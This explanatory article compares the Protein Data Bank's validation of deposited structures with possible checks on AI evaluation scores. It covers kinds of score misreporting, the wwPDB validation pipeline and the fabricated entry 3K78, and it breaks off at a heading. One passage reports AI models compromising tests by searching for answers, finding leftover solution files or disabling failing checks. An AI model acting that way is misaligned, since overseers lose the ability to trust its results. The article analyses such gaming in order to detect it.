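# Checking AI evaluation results before release: what the Protein Data Bank's validation can and cannot teach

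## Protein structures, AI test scores and the people who report them

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins, nucleic acids and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 and now holds more than 230,000 structures. The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), a partnership of data centers in the United States, Europe and Asia, has run it since 2003. Researchers deposit the structures they work out, and most journals require this for publication. Anyone can download the entries for free. Before an entry goes public, the wwPDB compares the structure with the measurements used to work it out and reports how well the two agree.

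The most quoted results in artificial intelligence are test scores. A company releases a model and publishes the model's percentage scores on tests of mathematics, programming or scientific knowledge. Customers, investors and governments read these scores, and the company that built the model usually produces them. Whether a shared registry of AI test results could run a check like the PDB's, and which false results it would catch, depends on what can go wrong with a score and on what the people reporting it stand to gain.

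### What a protein structure is

More than four in five PDB entries come from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, send X-rays through it and record the pattern of spots that the scattered beam makes on a detector. The detector measures the brightness of each spot but not the phase of each scattered wave (how far along its cycle it was on arrival), which researchers also need to work out the structure. In more than nine cases in ten, they now get a first estimate of the phases from a similar structure that someone has already solved or computed.

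Brightness and phase together give a map of where the electrons are, which is sharp for a good crystal and blurred for a poor one. The researchers fit atoms into the map, and a program adjusts the atoms until the pattern they would produce resembles the recorded one. The result is an atomic model, a list of proposed positions. It can be wrong for several reasons. The borrowed phases can bias the map toward the structure they came from, a blurred map may allow more than one path for the protein chain, and a program with too much freedom to adjust the atoms will fit the noise as well as the signal.

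A strange-looking model can still be correct, though. In *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank*, Gore, Sanz García and colleagues (2017) give the example of one building block in the protein annexin. The standard test of backbone shape always flags it as an outlier, but it is real and helps to hold a calcium ion. Such unusual features need convincing experimental evidence, which is one reason the archive collects the data as well as the model. For crystal structures, it requires the structure factors, which are the processed measurements from the spots. It encourages researchers to deposit the raw detector images elsewhere but does not require this.

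### From one question to a headline percentage

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, run under a stated setup and reported as a score. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 items that people find easy. In one item, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them (the answer is 4).

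When a developer wants its model's score on such a test, software called the harness sends the model the picture and the question, along with the testers' chosen instructions and settings. The model writes back, perhaps with a paragraph of reasoning that ends with the word "four". A grader, which can be a few lines of code, a second AI model or a person, then decides whether the answer is correct. A crude grader that searches for the digit 4 would mark "four" wrong. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) is about this weakness. To the extent that a score changes with the rule for extracting answers, it measures that rule. The harness stores the prompt, the output and the mark in a record called the transcript. It repeats this process for the other 543 items and averages the marks. A model with 528 correct answers gets a headline score of 97%.

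Evaluators also choose how to average the results. The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% on single tries. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a simple example. A system that succeeds on 75% of its tries will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, but it will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time. All three percentages are correct, so a reader can't interpret any of them without knowing how successes were counted.

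Many newer tests examine agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to finish a task. The score reflects both the model and its scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions around it. An agent's transcript includes every tool call, but even a full transcript may not show whether the agent succeeded. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message says that the flight is booked, but the agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

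The setup can change a score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project to collect AI results in one common format, cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The scores were 63.7 and 48.8. Neither was false; they came from different harnesses.

In the comparison with the PDB, the score corresponds to the atomic model and the transcripts to the structure factors.

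### Six kinds of misreporting

Misreporting here means publishing a result that differs, by accident or on purpose, from what a sound and fully described run of the stated test would have shown. Faults in the test itself do not count. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models through 5,406 multiple-choice items and found 63 wrong answer keys. A developer that faithfully reports its MMLU score is not misreporting, even though those errors affect the score.

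The coffee-mug test can illustrate all six kinds.

| Kind | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | Someone made an honest slip in copying, labeling or uploading. | A score of 79% goes into the form as 97%. |
| Altered record | The run took place, and someone changed its transcripts or marks afterwards. | An answer of 3 becomes a 4 in the stored file. |
| Forged record | The run did not take place as described, and someone made up a record of it. | A stronger model writes the answers, and the file carries the weaker model's name. |
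| Selected result | The record is genuine, and the depositor left out other results that would change the picture. | The developer runs the test five times and submits the best run. |
| Compromised test | The record is genuine, but the model or its developer had access to the questions or answers, or the model found a way around the task. | The picture and its answer were in the training data. |
| Weak testing | The record is genuine, but the setup kept the model from showing what it can do. | The harness shrinks the picture until the steam disappears. |

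Altering or forging a record takes intent, but selective reporting, a compromised test or weak testing may be deliberate or may result from carelessness or habit. The files will often look the same in each case.

Publishing only the best of several runs can raise a reported score considerably. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one unchanged setup on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4%. They varied partly because the agent took different paths each time and partly because the grader, an AI model, wrote new marking criteria for every run. A developer who published only the best run would report a score more than seven points above the mean.

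Developers can also choose which tests to report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes that organizations publish the benchmarks that show their own model's strengths. Two of the Indian models it covers, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a science test widely used internationally. Readers can't tell from the public record whether nobody ran the test on these models or somebody did and kept the score private.

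Tests usually become compromised through contamination, where test items get into the training data. A model can also compromise a test while taking it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, lists models that search for answers online, find solution files left in the test environment, or disable the checks they are failing.

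Contamination is hard to establish from outside. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, describes a suggestive case from October 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced its main index with a version in which about 60% of the test involves private questions or withheld answers, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, dropped from fourth place to ninth. The drop is consistent with the model having been prepared on the old public questions, but also with the physicist Stephen Hsu's suggestion that Chinese developers had put less work into mathematics and science.

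Unlike the other problems, weak testing makes a model look worse than it is. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the work of getting a model to show its ability. They try different prompts, let the model reason for longer, allow more attempts, and deal with refusals. According to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a test without elicitation may miss abilities that the model has but does not display under default settings. The transcripts show the same poor answers whether the tester was short of time or hoping for a low score.

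### Who gains from the number

An interested party is a depositor who gains or loses depending on the result. Almost everyone who reports a result is one to some degree, so the useful questions are how much they stand to gain or lose and which result would benefit them.

Crystallographers publish papers on the structures they solve, and those papers help them get jobs and grants. By January 2023, about 84% of the structures in the PDB had appeared in a journal article. Drug companies also deposit structures, which may matter for their products. Still, the reward usually comes from solving a structure at all, and few people outside the laboratory care whether a given loop of the chain points left or right. A protein also can't be trained to produce a better result, as an AI model can.

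An AI developer has more money at stake in the score itself. High scores attract customers and investors, and developers advertise them. When Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model in October 2026, Pearl notes, it cited the model's first place on the Artificial Analysis index in the second sentence. The developer also chooses the training data, usually picks the settings and sometimes writes the test. *Humanity's First Exam* comes from researchers at Google and ranks Google's models alongside others.

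On some tests, developers have reason to want a low score. Developers and regulators use tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons, to help decide whether a model is safe to release. A high score can lead to extra safeguards, a delayed launch or questions from a government. So a developer may want the same model to score high on a programming test and low on a hacking test, although both require much the same skills. Choosing which results to report can help with either aim. Weak testing can help a developer get a low score for its own model, and testing rivals' models carelessly makes its own look better in comparison.

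Outside checks on any of this are rare, at least in developers' published reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight of the 40 included a third-party evaluation. Eight reran the competing models under a single setup, while 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, which may have used different conditions.

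Batzner and colleagues' format has a field that labels a result first-party if the model's developer ran the test and third-party if someone independent did, because incentives and trustworthiness can differ between them. The labels are useful, but some third parties are more independent than others. An outside tester may take money from the developer or need its permission for early access to a model. Artificial Analysis, for example, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon before Google released it, which is hard to do without Google's cooperation.

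### Three kinds of check

A schema check tests whether a submission has the right fields and data types. A clerk handling travel expenses does the same when first checking that a claim form has a date, a numeric amount and a signature. *Every Eval Ever* runs a schema check on each record it receives, looking for the required fields, the right data types and values from the permitted lists, so a false score in the correct format passes.

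A consistency check tests whether a result follows from the evidence deposited with it, as when a clerk adds up receipts and compares the sum with the total on a form. The PDB runs such a check when it compares an atomic model with its structure factors. Similarly, a script that accompanies *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* recomputes the paper's numbers from stored results and stops if any of them fails to match. A companion test plants known errors to make sure that the script catches them. The paper notes that this establishes only that the manuscript agrees with its files, which could still be wrong.

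Finally, the clerk can telephone the hotel and ask whether the employee stayed there. If an employee prints a false hotel bill and copies the amount correctly onto the form, the form is complete and the sums agree, so only the call will expose the false bill. The call is a provenance check, which tests whether the evidence came from the event it is supposed to record. For an AI score, that event is a particular model answering particular questions under the stated setup.

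## How the PDB checks a structure before release

In the mid-1980s, crystallographers realized that published structures could be seriously wrong. The field took about 25 years to agree that every new structure should come with its experimental data and that the archive should check both. *Implementing an X-ray validation pipeline for the Protein Data Bank* (Gore, Velankar and Kleywegt, 2012) calls this process painful at times. The PDB has required structure factors for new crystal structures since February 2008. Before the reform, the PDB's own checks were narrow and dealt mainly with features such as bond lengths, bond angles and the shape of the protein's backbone.

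In April 2008 the wwPDB invited experts, including several who had written the leading checking programs, to a workshop in Hinxton, England, to choose a better set of checks. The group, called the X-ray Validation Task Force, published its conclusions three years later in *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (Read, Adams and colleagues, 2011). The group noted that a few prominent structures had still turned out to be entirely incorrect, wrong in essential features or probably fabricated, although checking tools were in wide use. Its members worried that such cases, and the time it took to uncover them, would reduce users' confidence in the whole archive. They recommended a standard report on every entry, with a summary for journal referees, and wanted depositors to have the report before publication.

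The wwPDB set up similar task forces for electron microscopy and for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which studies molecules through their behavior in a strong magnetic field. In 2014 it introduced OneDep, a single system that depositors to all its data centers use to upload files and receive reports.

### Uploading an entry

Suppose a university laboratory has worked out the crystal structure of an enzyme with a drug molecule bound to it. Under the wwPDB (2025) deposition policies, the laboratory must upload the atomic model and the structure factors. It must also give the sequence of the protein in its sample, the organism the protein came from, and the chemistry of the drug, and describe the experiment and how it worked out the structure. The head of the research group must be one of the contacts for the entry. If the laboratory processed its measurements in an unusual way,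 it should also make the raw data available through another archive.

The PDB's policies allow only structures based substantially on measurements of real samples. Since October 2006, the archive has not accepted purely computational models.

OneDep begins with a schema check. *Worldwide Protein Data Bank biocuration supporting open access* (Young, Westbrook and colleagues, 2018) describes a data dictionary of almost 7,000 items, which defines every field that an entry can contain. By then 2,280 of the items were mandatory, up from 1,249 before OneDep. About 600 fields accept only values from a fixed list, such as the names of instruments or programs. Numerical fields can have hard limits, or soft limits that trigger a warning. For example, one field records how far repeated measurements of the same spots disagreed, and its value is normally between 0.01 and 0.2. A depositor who types 13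 instead of 0.13 gets a warning, but one who types 0.13 instead of 0.18 does not, because both values are within the normal range.

OneDep then calculates a preliminary validation report, with "Not For Manuscript Review" printed across every page. The laboratory must review and accept this report before it can submit the entry. The wwPDB strongly encourages the laboratory to fix any problems, and the laboratory can upload better files first, but it can also accept a bad report without fixing them. The wwPDB also runs a public server where anyone can test a structure anonymously before depositing it. In 2017 researchers and their software used the server about 600 times a week, according to Gore and colleagues.

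The checks in the report fall into three groups, as all the task forces recommended. Some test only the atomic model, some test only the measurements, and the rest test how well the model fits the measurements.

### Checks on the atomic model

A protein is a chain of linked amino acids, called residues. Each residue contributes a short stretch of backbone and has a side chain that sticks out from it. Chemists know from many other molecules what the bond lengths and angles should be, and the software lists any in the model that are more than five standard deviations from the expected value.

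Good bond lengths are weak evidence that a model is correct, because the programs that fit atoms to the data already pull bond lengths and angles toward their expected values. The task force therefore gave more weight to features that these programs rarely control directly. Three of these features appear at the top of each report.

**Ramachandran outliers** are residues where the backbone twists in an unusual way. Two angles describe the twist at each residue, and a Ramachandran plot charts one against the other. When researchers plot only good structures, more than half of the main plot is empty. Read and colleagues plotted 582,000 residues from 4,400 carefully filtered entries. A residue is an outlier if it falls outside the regions that contain 99.95% of the residues in such high-quality data, so a good structure should have about one outlier per 2,000 residues. The report gives the percentage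 of assessable residues that are outliers. An enzyme with 400 assessable residues and 20 outliers would score 5%, which is very poor.

**Side-chain outliers** work in much the same way. A side chain can rotate around its bonds, but it usually settles into one of a few preferred shapes. The score is the percentage of residues whose side chain is not close to any of these shapes.

**Clashscore** measures how often a model places two unbonded atoms closer together than they could really be. Many of the most informative clashes involve hydrogen atoms, which are too faint to see in most X-ray maps, so the software adds them before checking. It counts a clash wherever two unbonded atoms overlap by at least 0.4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). The clashscore is the number of clashes per 1,000 atoms, so 12 clashes among 4,000 atoms give a score of 3.

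Several of these checks often point to the same mistake. Read and colleagues show a threonine (an amino acid) whose side chain had been fitted backward, which moved some atoms by several ångströms. The error produced clashes, an unusual side-chain shape and two bond angles five and seven standard deviations off. Turning the side chain around fixed all of these problems.

The drug molecule needs a different check because the PDB may contain few or no copies of it. A program called Mogul breaks the molecule into fragments and compares each with similar fragments in the Cambridge Structural Database, a collection of small-molecule crystal structures. The report also flags any atom with the wrong chirality, meaning the groups around it form the mirror image of the correct arrangement.

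Any of these flags may be a real feature, like the calcium-binding residue in annexin. The wwPDB (2025) explains in its guide to the X-ray reports that telling an error from a real feature usually takes a careful look at the electron density map, which shows where the electrons are. It advises extra care with outliers in places that matter for the protein's function, such as the site where the drug binds, and recommends discussing them in the paper.

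### Checks on the measurements

The second group of checks tests the structure factors without using the atomic model. The simplest is completeness, the percentage of expected spots that the laboratory recorded. Another compares the strength of the signal with the noise.

Other tests rely on the statistics of diffraction. The brightness of the spots from a normal crystal follows a known distribution, so the software can look for extremely unlikely values. If more than 0.1% of the measurements are such outliers, the data generally have a basic problem, unless the molecules in the crystal repeat in a particular regular way. Fewer than 1% of the datasets in the archive exceeded that threshold when the task force chose it.

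The distribution also changes when a crystal is twinned, meaning that it consists of two or more parts with different orientations whose spots lie on top of one another. One test for twinning gives 0.5 for a normal crystal and 0.375 for a perfectly twinned one. Fitting programs can allow for twinning, so the data are still usable. The task force wanted to flag heavy twinning as a concern only when the depositor had apparently overlooked it.

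These tests find faults in crystals and in data processing. Their designers were thinking mainly of researchers who had missed something about their own data.

### Checks on the fit between them

The third group is the consistency check proper. From the positions of the atoms, a program can calculate what the measurements should have been. It works with the amplitude of each scattered wave, which is the square root of the spot's intensity. The standard measure of mismatch, R, is the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and calculated amplitudes, divided by the sum of the observed amplitudes:

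R = Σ |F(observed) − F(calculated)| / Σ F(observed)

A real dataset has thousands of measurements, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Measurement | Observed amplitude | Calculated amplitude | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Sum | 280 | 270 | 30 |

Here R is 30/280, or about 0.11. A perfect fit would give 0, and lower is better.

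R can be misleadingly low because the fitting program works to reduce it and can do so by fitting noise. Crystallographers therefore set aside a small share of the measurements, typically 5% to 10%, and fit the model to the rest. R-free is R calculated on the measurements they set aside. It should be somewhat higher than R, but a much higher R-free suggests that the program has overfitted the data.

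The depositor chooses the measurements for R-free and marks them in the uploaded file. The PDB can repeat the calculation, but it can't tell from the file whether the laboratory kept those measurements out of the fitting. If the laboratory used them, R-free will be too low. This can also happen by accident. A crystal's symmetry can make two measurements nearly identical, and if one is used for fitting and the other for R-free, the second is no longer an independent test. Test questions that leak into an AI model's training data also stop being an independent test.

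The report lists the depositor's R and R-free next to values that the wwPDB has recalculated from the uploaded files. According to Gore and colleagues, good agreement shows that the depositor uploaded the right data and that OneDep interpreted them correctly. The values can also differ for harmless reasons. The wwPDB tries to use the same fitting program as the depositor, but according to its FAQ, it does not support one called BUSTER, whose R values are not directly comparable with those of other programs.

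Because R and R-free describe the whole structure, they can be good even when a loop or a drug molecule is in the wrong place. To find local errors, the software compares two electron density maps around each residue, one calculated from the atomic model alone and the other from the model and the measurements together. The real-space R value (RSR) is the sum of the absolute differences between the maps at a grid of points, divided by the sum of the absolute values of their combined density at those points.

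Some kinds of residue naturally fit worse than others, particularly those with long, flexible side chains on the protein's surface. The fit also depends on resolution, the finest detail the data can show (also measured in ångströms, with smaller numbers being better). **RSRZ** corrects for both by measuring how many standard deviations a residue's RSR is above or below the average for residues of the same type at similar resolution. If lysines at the laboratory's resolution have an average RSR of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a lysine with an RSR of 0.30 has an RSRZ of 3. A residue with an RSRZ above 2 is an outlier, and the headline score is the percentage of residues that are outliers.

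RSRZ is not fully independent of the atomic model. The detector does not record phases, so the map that represents the observations has to use phases from the model. The software can also calculate maps incorrectly, and the wwPDB has apologized for false alarms with some low-resolution structures and some twinned crystals.

RSRZ needs many copies of the same residue for comparison, so the software can't calculate it for most drug molecules. Instead, it reports their RSR and a correlation between the two maps. The wwPDB used to report another measure for such molecules but dropped it after finding that it was sometimes misleading.

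### Reading the scores

Few users of the PDB know what a good clashscore is, so the first page of the report gives the main scores as percentiles. Each score has a bar that runs from red (worse) to blue (better), with two markers. One marker shows how the entry compares with all the structures in the archive that have that score, and the other shows how it compares with only those of similar resolution. In the wwPDB report on entry 7QRJ, for example, which has a resolution of 1.38 Å, the software ranked R-free against 130,704 entries in the whole archive and against 2,907 with a resolution between 1.36 and 1.40 Å. The comparison with the whole archive helps someone who wants a reliable structure, while the narrower one is fairer to the depositor, who may have done excellent work on a difficult crystal.

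No single score is enough to judge a structure. *Worldwide Protein Data Bank validation information* (Smart, Horský and colleagues, 2018) compares two entries for the same bacterial enzyme, one of them a mutant with another molecule bound to it. Both have a resolution of 1.8 Å and an R-free of 0.20, and their R values are 0.18 and 0.17, but their Ramachandran outliers, clashscores and RSRZ outliers differ considerably. For this reason, the wwPDB's European data center uses the harmonic mean of several percentiles when it ranks search results. A single bad score pulls this mean down sharply. An entry with percentiles of 90 and 10 has an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18.

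### What the staff do

Once the laboratory accepts the preliminary report and submits the structure, the entry gets a PDB code and goes to a biocurator, a specialist who checks and annotates structures. Young and colleagues counted 17 biocurators across the wwPDB in 2018. The archive had received 11,641 depositions in 2016, or nearly 700 for each of those 17.

The biocurator starts with an automatic list of errors and inconsistencies, then works through the entry piece by piece. For the laboratory's enzyme this would include the following steps:

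- identifying the drug, by comparing it with the wwPDB's dictionary of chemical components and adding a new definition if there is no match;
- comparing the protein sequence that the laboratory gave with the one in the atomic model and with a public sequence database, and asking about any differences that the laboratory has not explained;
- working out whether the enzyme functions alone or in a group of several copies, with the help of a prediction program and any evidence from the laboratory;
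- looking at the drug in the electron density map;
- running the full validation software and writing to the laboratory about the main problems.

Much of this is beyond the preliminary report. For example, it takes the sequence from the atomic model and does not compare it with anything else.

Biocurators mostly ask depositors about chemistry. In the correspondence that Young and colleagues analyzed, wrong chirality accounted for about 26% of the issues, bad links in the backbone for 24%, clashes for 12%, sequence differences for 8%, and poor fit to the electron density for only about 5%. Over one six-month period, biocurators raised at least one of these common issues for about 13% of depositions.

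Depositors responded by replacing their files for 29% of depositions in 2015 and 25% in 2016. This is the most direct evidence that the procedure changes what goes into the archive, although the figures do not measure how much better the new files were. Gore and colleagues report that poor scores for bound molecules were one of the main reasons depositors went back to improve a model.

### From the official report to release

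After the biocurator finishes, OneDep produces the official validation report. It is confidential, and the wwPDB sends it only to the depositors, who can pass it to a journal. The wwPDB encourages all journals to ask for it. Its 2026 list of journals that require the report includes *Nature*, *eLife*, *The Journal of Biological Chemistry* and the journals of the International Union of Crystallography. The report contains neither the atomic model nor the measurements, and the wwPDB does not give unreleased files to reviewers. Reviewers who want to look at the electron density have to ask the authors.

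The laboratory has three weeks to respond to the official report. If it doesn't respond and there are no outstanding issues, the wwPDB treats the entry as approved. The laboratory can ask the wwPDB to release the entry immediately, on a certain date, or when a paper appears. In the first quarter of 2026, 84.6% of depositors chose to wait for the paper, according to *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026), an update from RCSB PDB, the American data center. If the wwPDB finds the entry's code in a published paper or a preprint, it releases the entry.

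An entry can stay on hold for up to a year, after which it must be released or withdrawn. The laboratory may withdraw it earlier if no paper describing it has appeared, but the entry's code and status stay on a public list. The laboratory can ask the wwPDB to leave the title and the authors' names off that list.

The PDB releases new entries every Wednesday, after a last check of the files. Each entry includes the atomic model, the structure factors and the public version of the validation report, so anyone can repeat the calculations. The report comes as a document for people to read and as a data file that molecular viewers can use to color the problem areas.

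Once a year the wwPDB regenerates the reports for the whole archive with its latest software and recalculates the percentiles. A structure's percentile can therefore fall even if its files haven't changed, because newer entries tend to be better. Older versions of the reports remain available in yearly snapshots. The updates also correct mistakes in the checks. The wwPDB's *Updated Validation Reports for Released PDB and EMDB Entries* (2026) explains that the software had been finding too few comparisons for some very common chemical groups, including adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA, which made some diagrams of molecular quality wrong. Global Phasing, an outside software company, had noticed the problem.

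### What happens to an entry with problems

The PDB's policies commit it to accepting every experimentally determined structure that meets its minimum requirements, which cover the files and information a depositor must supply. These requirements set no limit for R-free, clashscore or any other quality score.

When a structure gets a bad validation report, biocurators work with the authors to resolve issues such as impossible bond lengths, unusual chemistry, water molecules far from the protein or a sequence that does not match. Outliers that turn out to be real can stay. If issues remain and no paper has appeared, the wwPDB withdraws the entry when its one-year hold runs out. If a paper describing the structure is available, the wwPDB releases the entry with a caveat record, which is a warning in the entry's own file. It may also reverse a recent withdrawal if a paper comes out afterwards.

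Publication can therefore bring a doubtful structure into the archive. The rule is reasonable for an archive of the scientific record, because readers of the paper can then examine the structure for themselves. But it leaves journals to decide whether a structure is good enough to publish, and some journals do not ask for the validation report.

Users therefore have to read the validation reports as well. Young and colleagues give the example of entry 1ZK4, an enzyme structure published in 2005. It includes a helper molecule, NADP, with an RSR of 0.67. According to the wwPDB's guide, values approaching or above 0.4 are a sign of a poor fit or low resolution. This structure's resolution was very good, so the value suggests a poor fit. The report shows the problem, but the molecule is still in the entry.

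### Whether structures have improved

Gore and colleagues looked at quality scores for structures from 1995 to 2016. For protein crystal structures, the spread of Ramachandran scores stayed about the same until around 2005, then began to narrow as the worst structures became rarer. Of the released X-ray structures deposited in 2016, only 25 (0.2%) had more than 5% Ramachandran outliers. Side-chain outliers and clashscores followed similar trends.

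The same three scores showed no perceptible change for NMR structures after 2006. The bond lengths and angles of small molecules bound to proteins had not improved in a decade.

Crystal structures began improving about eight years before depositors first received validation reports in August 2013, so it is hard to credit the reports with the gains. By then the PDB had been requiring structure factors for five years, and the programs for building and checking models had become much better.

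Researchers have also disagreed about whether the reports improved the structures deposited after the change. In *Multivariate Analyses of Quality Metrics for Crystal Structures in the PDB Archive*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2017) compared depositions from 2012 and 2013 with those from 2014 and 2015. They credited the reports with improvements that were largely independent of resolution and molecular size, but found no significant improvement for bound molecules. Smart and colleagues replied that the improvements looked like a continuation of long-term trends, which made their cause hard to identify. They thought several things had probably helped, including greater awareness among depositors, easier access to checking software and the journals' requirements. The 2017 study also had no comparison group of depositors who went without the reports.

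The results that stayed flat do not clearly show whether the reports work either. NMR uses different data and has its own sources of error, and the reports on existing NMR entries became public only in May 2016, near the end of the period. The small molecules are more informative, because the reports checked their geometry and it still had not improved by 2016. One possible reason is that the preliminary reports sometimes had a molecule's chemistry wrong or lacked outliers that later appeared in the official report.

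In the typical structure, the share of residues that were RSRZ outliers rose from under 2% before 1997 to about 4% by 2007, perhaps because researchers were taking on larger and more difficult molecules. It later fell to around 3%. Smart and colleagues do not expect it to approach zero, since most maps have some blurred regions where atoms are hard to place.

They also warn that a clean report can become a goal in itself. A depositor can often improve a report by deleting the parts of the model that it flags, though this slightly raises R-free. Small adjustments can remove other flags without making the structure any more accurate. Scores used as targets for fitting are no longer an independent check. So geometry in the archive may have improved partly because the structures are better and partly because depositors have learned what the software flags.

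### Electron microscopy and the procedure in 2026

The procedure was developed around X-ray crystallography, but most new structures now come from electron microscopy. RCSB PDB counted 5,306 new depositions in the first quarter of 2026, of which 54.5% used electron microscopy, 44.5% crystallography and 1.0% NMR. In electron microscopy, researchers freeze many copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice, take pictures of them with an electron beam, and use software to combine the pictures into a three-dimensional map. They then build an atomic model to fit the map.

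Since September 2016, the wwPDB has required depositors of electron microscopy structures to submit the map along with the model, but for some years its reports on these entries checked only the model's geometry. In 2020, EMDataResource's *Updated Validation Reports for Released PDB Structures* announced that new reports would also analyze the map and test how well the model fitted it. The reports could also check the depositor's stated resolution, which is the closest equivalent in electron microscopy to recalculating a crystallographer's R. Researchers estimate resolution by splitting their images into two halves, making a map from each, and measuring how much detail the maps share. If the depositor had uploaded the two half maps, or the curve that shows their agreement, the report compared this estimate with the stated resolution.

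The newest addition is the Q-score, which measures how closely the map around each atom resembles what a clearly visible atom would produce. The wwPDB (2025) added a Q-score percentile bar to reports on entries released from October 1, 2025, and the April 2026 update extended it to existing entries. The average Q-score normally rises as resolution improves, so an unusual value for a given resolution may mean a poor fit, a poor map or a doubtful claim about resolution. wwPDB's *Paper Published*, a notice about the recommendations behind the measure, says that a percentile near 50 is typical for an entry's resolution. Notably low or high percentiles may deserve a closer look.

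Like structure factors, these maps are processed data. The wwPDB encourages researchers to put the original pictures in a separate archive but does not generally require it, so the check begins after the depositor's software has turned the pictures into a map.

The archive held 246,905 structures at the start of 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026). Researchers deposited more than 20,000 structures in 2025 (wwPDB, 2025), over 70% more than in 2016. The software can run more checks as depositions increase, but biocurators still have to settle the difficult cases. In a talk in March 2026, RCSB PDB (2026) listed "flat funding with fixed biocuration resources" as an ongoing challenge.

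## Fabricated structures that came with data

The PDB checks an atomic model against measurements that the depositor supplies. Someone who invents a structure can invent the measurements too, and at least two protein crystallographers have done so. Their models fit the invented measurements about as well as real models fit real data. Other crystallographers exposed both frauds by studying the deposited data.

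### Entry 3K78

Entry 3K78, a crystal structure of a birch pollen protein that causes allergies, appeared in a 2010 *Journal of Immunology* paper from the University of Salzburg. Most of its authors studied allergies or the immune system, and one crystallographer was responsible for the structure. The entry listed an R of 0.273 and an R-free of 0.298 at 2.8 Å resolution. In *Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model*, Rupp (2012) recalculated both values from the deposited files and got 0.269 and 0.304. The PDB's current check makes the same comparison and would not have flagged differences this small.

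Rupp found the entry during a routine search of PDB_REDO, a public database that refits the atomic models in PDB entries to their data with newer software. The refitting had cut R to 0.126, unexpectedly low for such blurred data. When Rupp refitted the model himself, R fell to 0.019. Even structures at much better resolution can have an R of 0.17 or 0.18.

Real protein data never fit a model to within 2%, because parts of the molecule move, the water around it is disordered, and the instrument adds errors. Rupp concluded that a computer had calculated the "measurements" from an atomic model. Refitting had more or less recovered that model.

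The original R looked ordinary because the depositor had submitted a different model from the one used to generate the data. If someone had accidentally uploaded values calculated from the final model, R would have been close to zero from the start. At least 11 residues in 3K78 were out of place, and at those points the data better fitted 1FM4, an older structure of a nearly identical pollen protein. Either nobody had properly fitted the deposited model to the data, or somebody had altered the model afterwards.

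Rupp found several other clues, including the lack of any signal from water. Protein crystals contain a lot of disordered water between the molecules, which weakens the part of the diffraction pattern that carries the coarsest detail. The 3K78 data showed no such weakening. Two numbers describe the effect, and Rupp plotted them for about 40,000 PDB entries. Four stood out: 3K78, the fabricated entry 2HR0, and two entries whose depositors had uploaded calculated data by mistake and later corrected them. So the water test detects calculated data, whether or not the depositor meant to deceive.

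The stated uncertainties in 3K78 were also far too small. Each structure factor comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. Even with a good crystal, flaws in the instrument usually keep the strongest signals below about 30 times their uncertainty. In 3K78, the ratio of signal to uncertainty kept rising as the signals got stronger. At the finest level of detail, this ratio normally averages about 2, but in 3K78 it averaged over 20. Rupp could closely imitate the stated uncertainties with a random-number formula in a spreadsheet.

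The last clue was a clerical error. Crystallographers sometimes set their software to ignore atoms that they can't see in the map, such as the loose ends of side chains on the protein's surface. In 1FM4, nine residues had atoms marked this way. The same nine residues had marked atoms in 3K78, but the marks had shifted two places along the list of atoms, so the software ignored atoms in the middle of side chains, and even in the backbone, while keeping the tips beyond them. Real atoms scatter X-rays whether or not the software ignores them, so they should have appeared in the map. In 3K78 the map was blank at those atoms, because the data had been calculated from a model that also lacked them.

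Rupp submitted his analysis to a crystallography journal in January 2012. The journal's editors contacted the Salzburg authors on February 9, and the wwPDB removed the entry that month. Zaborsky, Brunner and colleagues, in *Response to Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model* (2012), reported that the co-author responsible for the structure had admitted fabricating the data. According to a note added before publication, he had since withdrawn the admission. Another co-author told Retraction Watch (*Protein structure retracted after investigation into highly improbable features*, 2012) that the withdrawal had come in a letter from a union. She said she had supplied real protein for the crystals, but the crystallization "obviously was never done".

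The university dismissed him. In 2013 the *Journal of Immunology* retracted the crystallographic part of the paper. Retraction Watch reproduced the notice in *A partial retraction appears for former Salzburg crystallographer who admitted misconduct* (2013). According to the notice, the Austrian Agency for Research Integrity had confirmed that he admitted misconduct over the crystallographic data. The agency gave its report only to the university and the researchers involved.

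### Entry 2HR0 and the Alabama case

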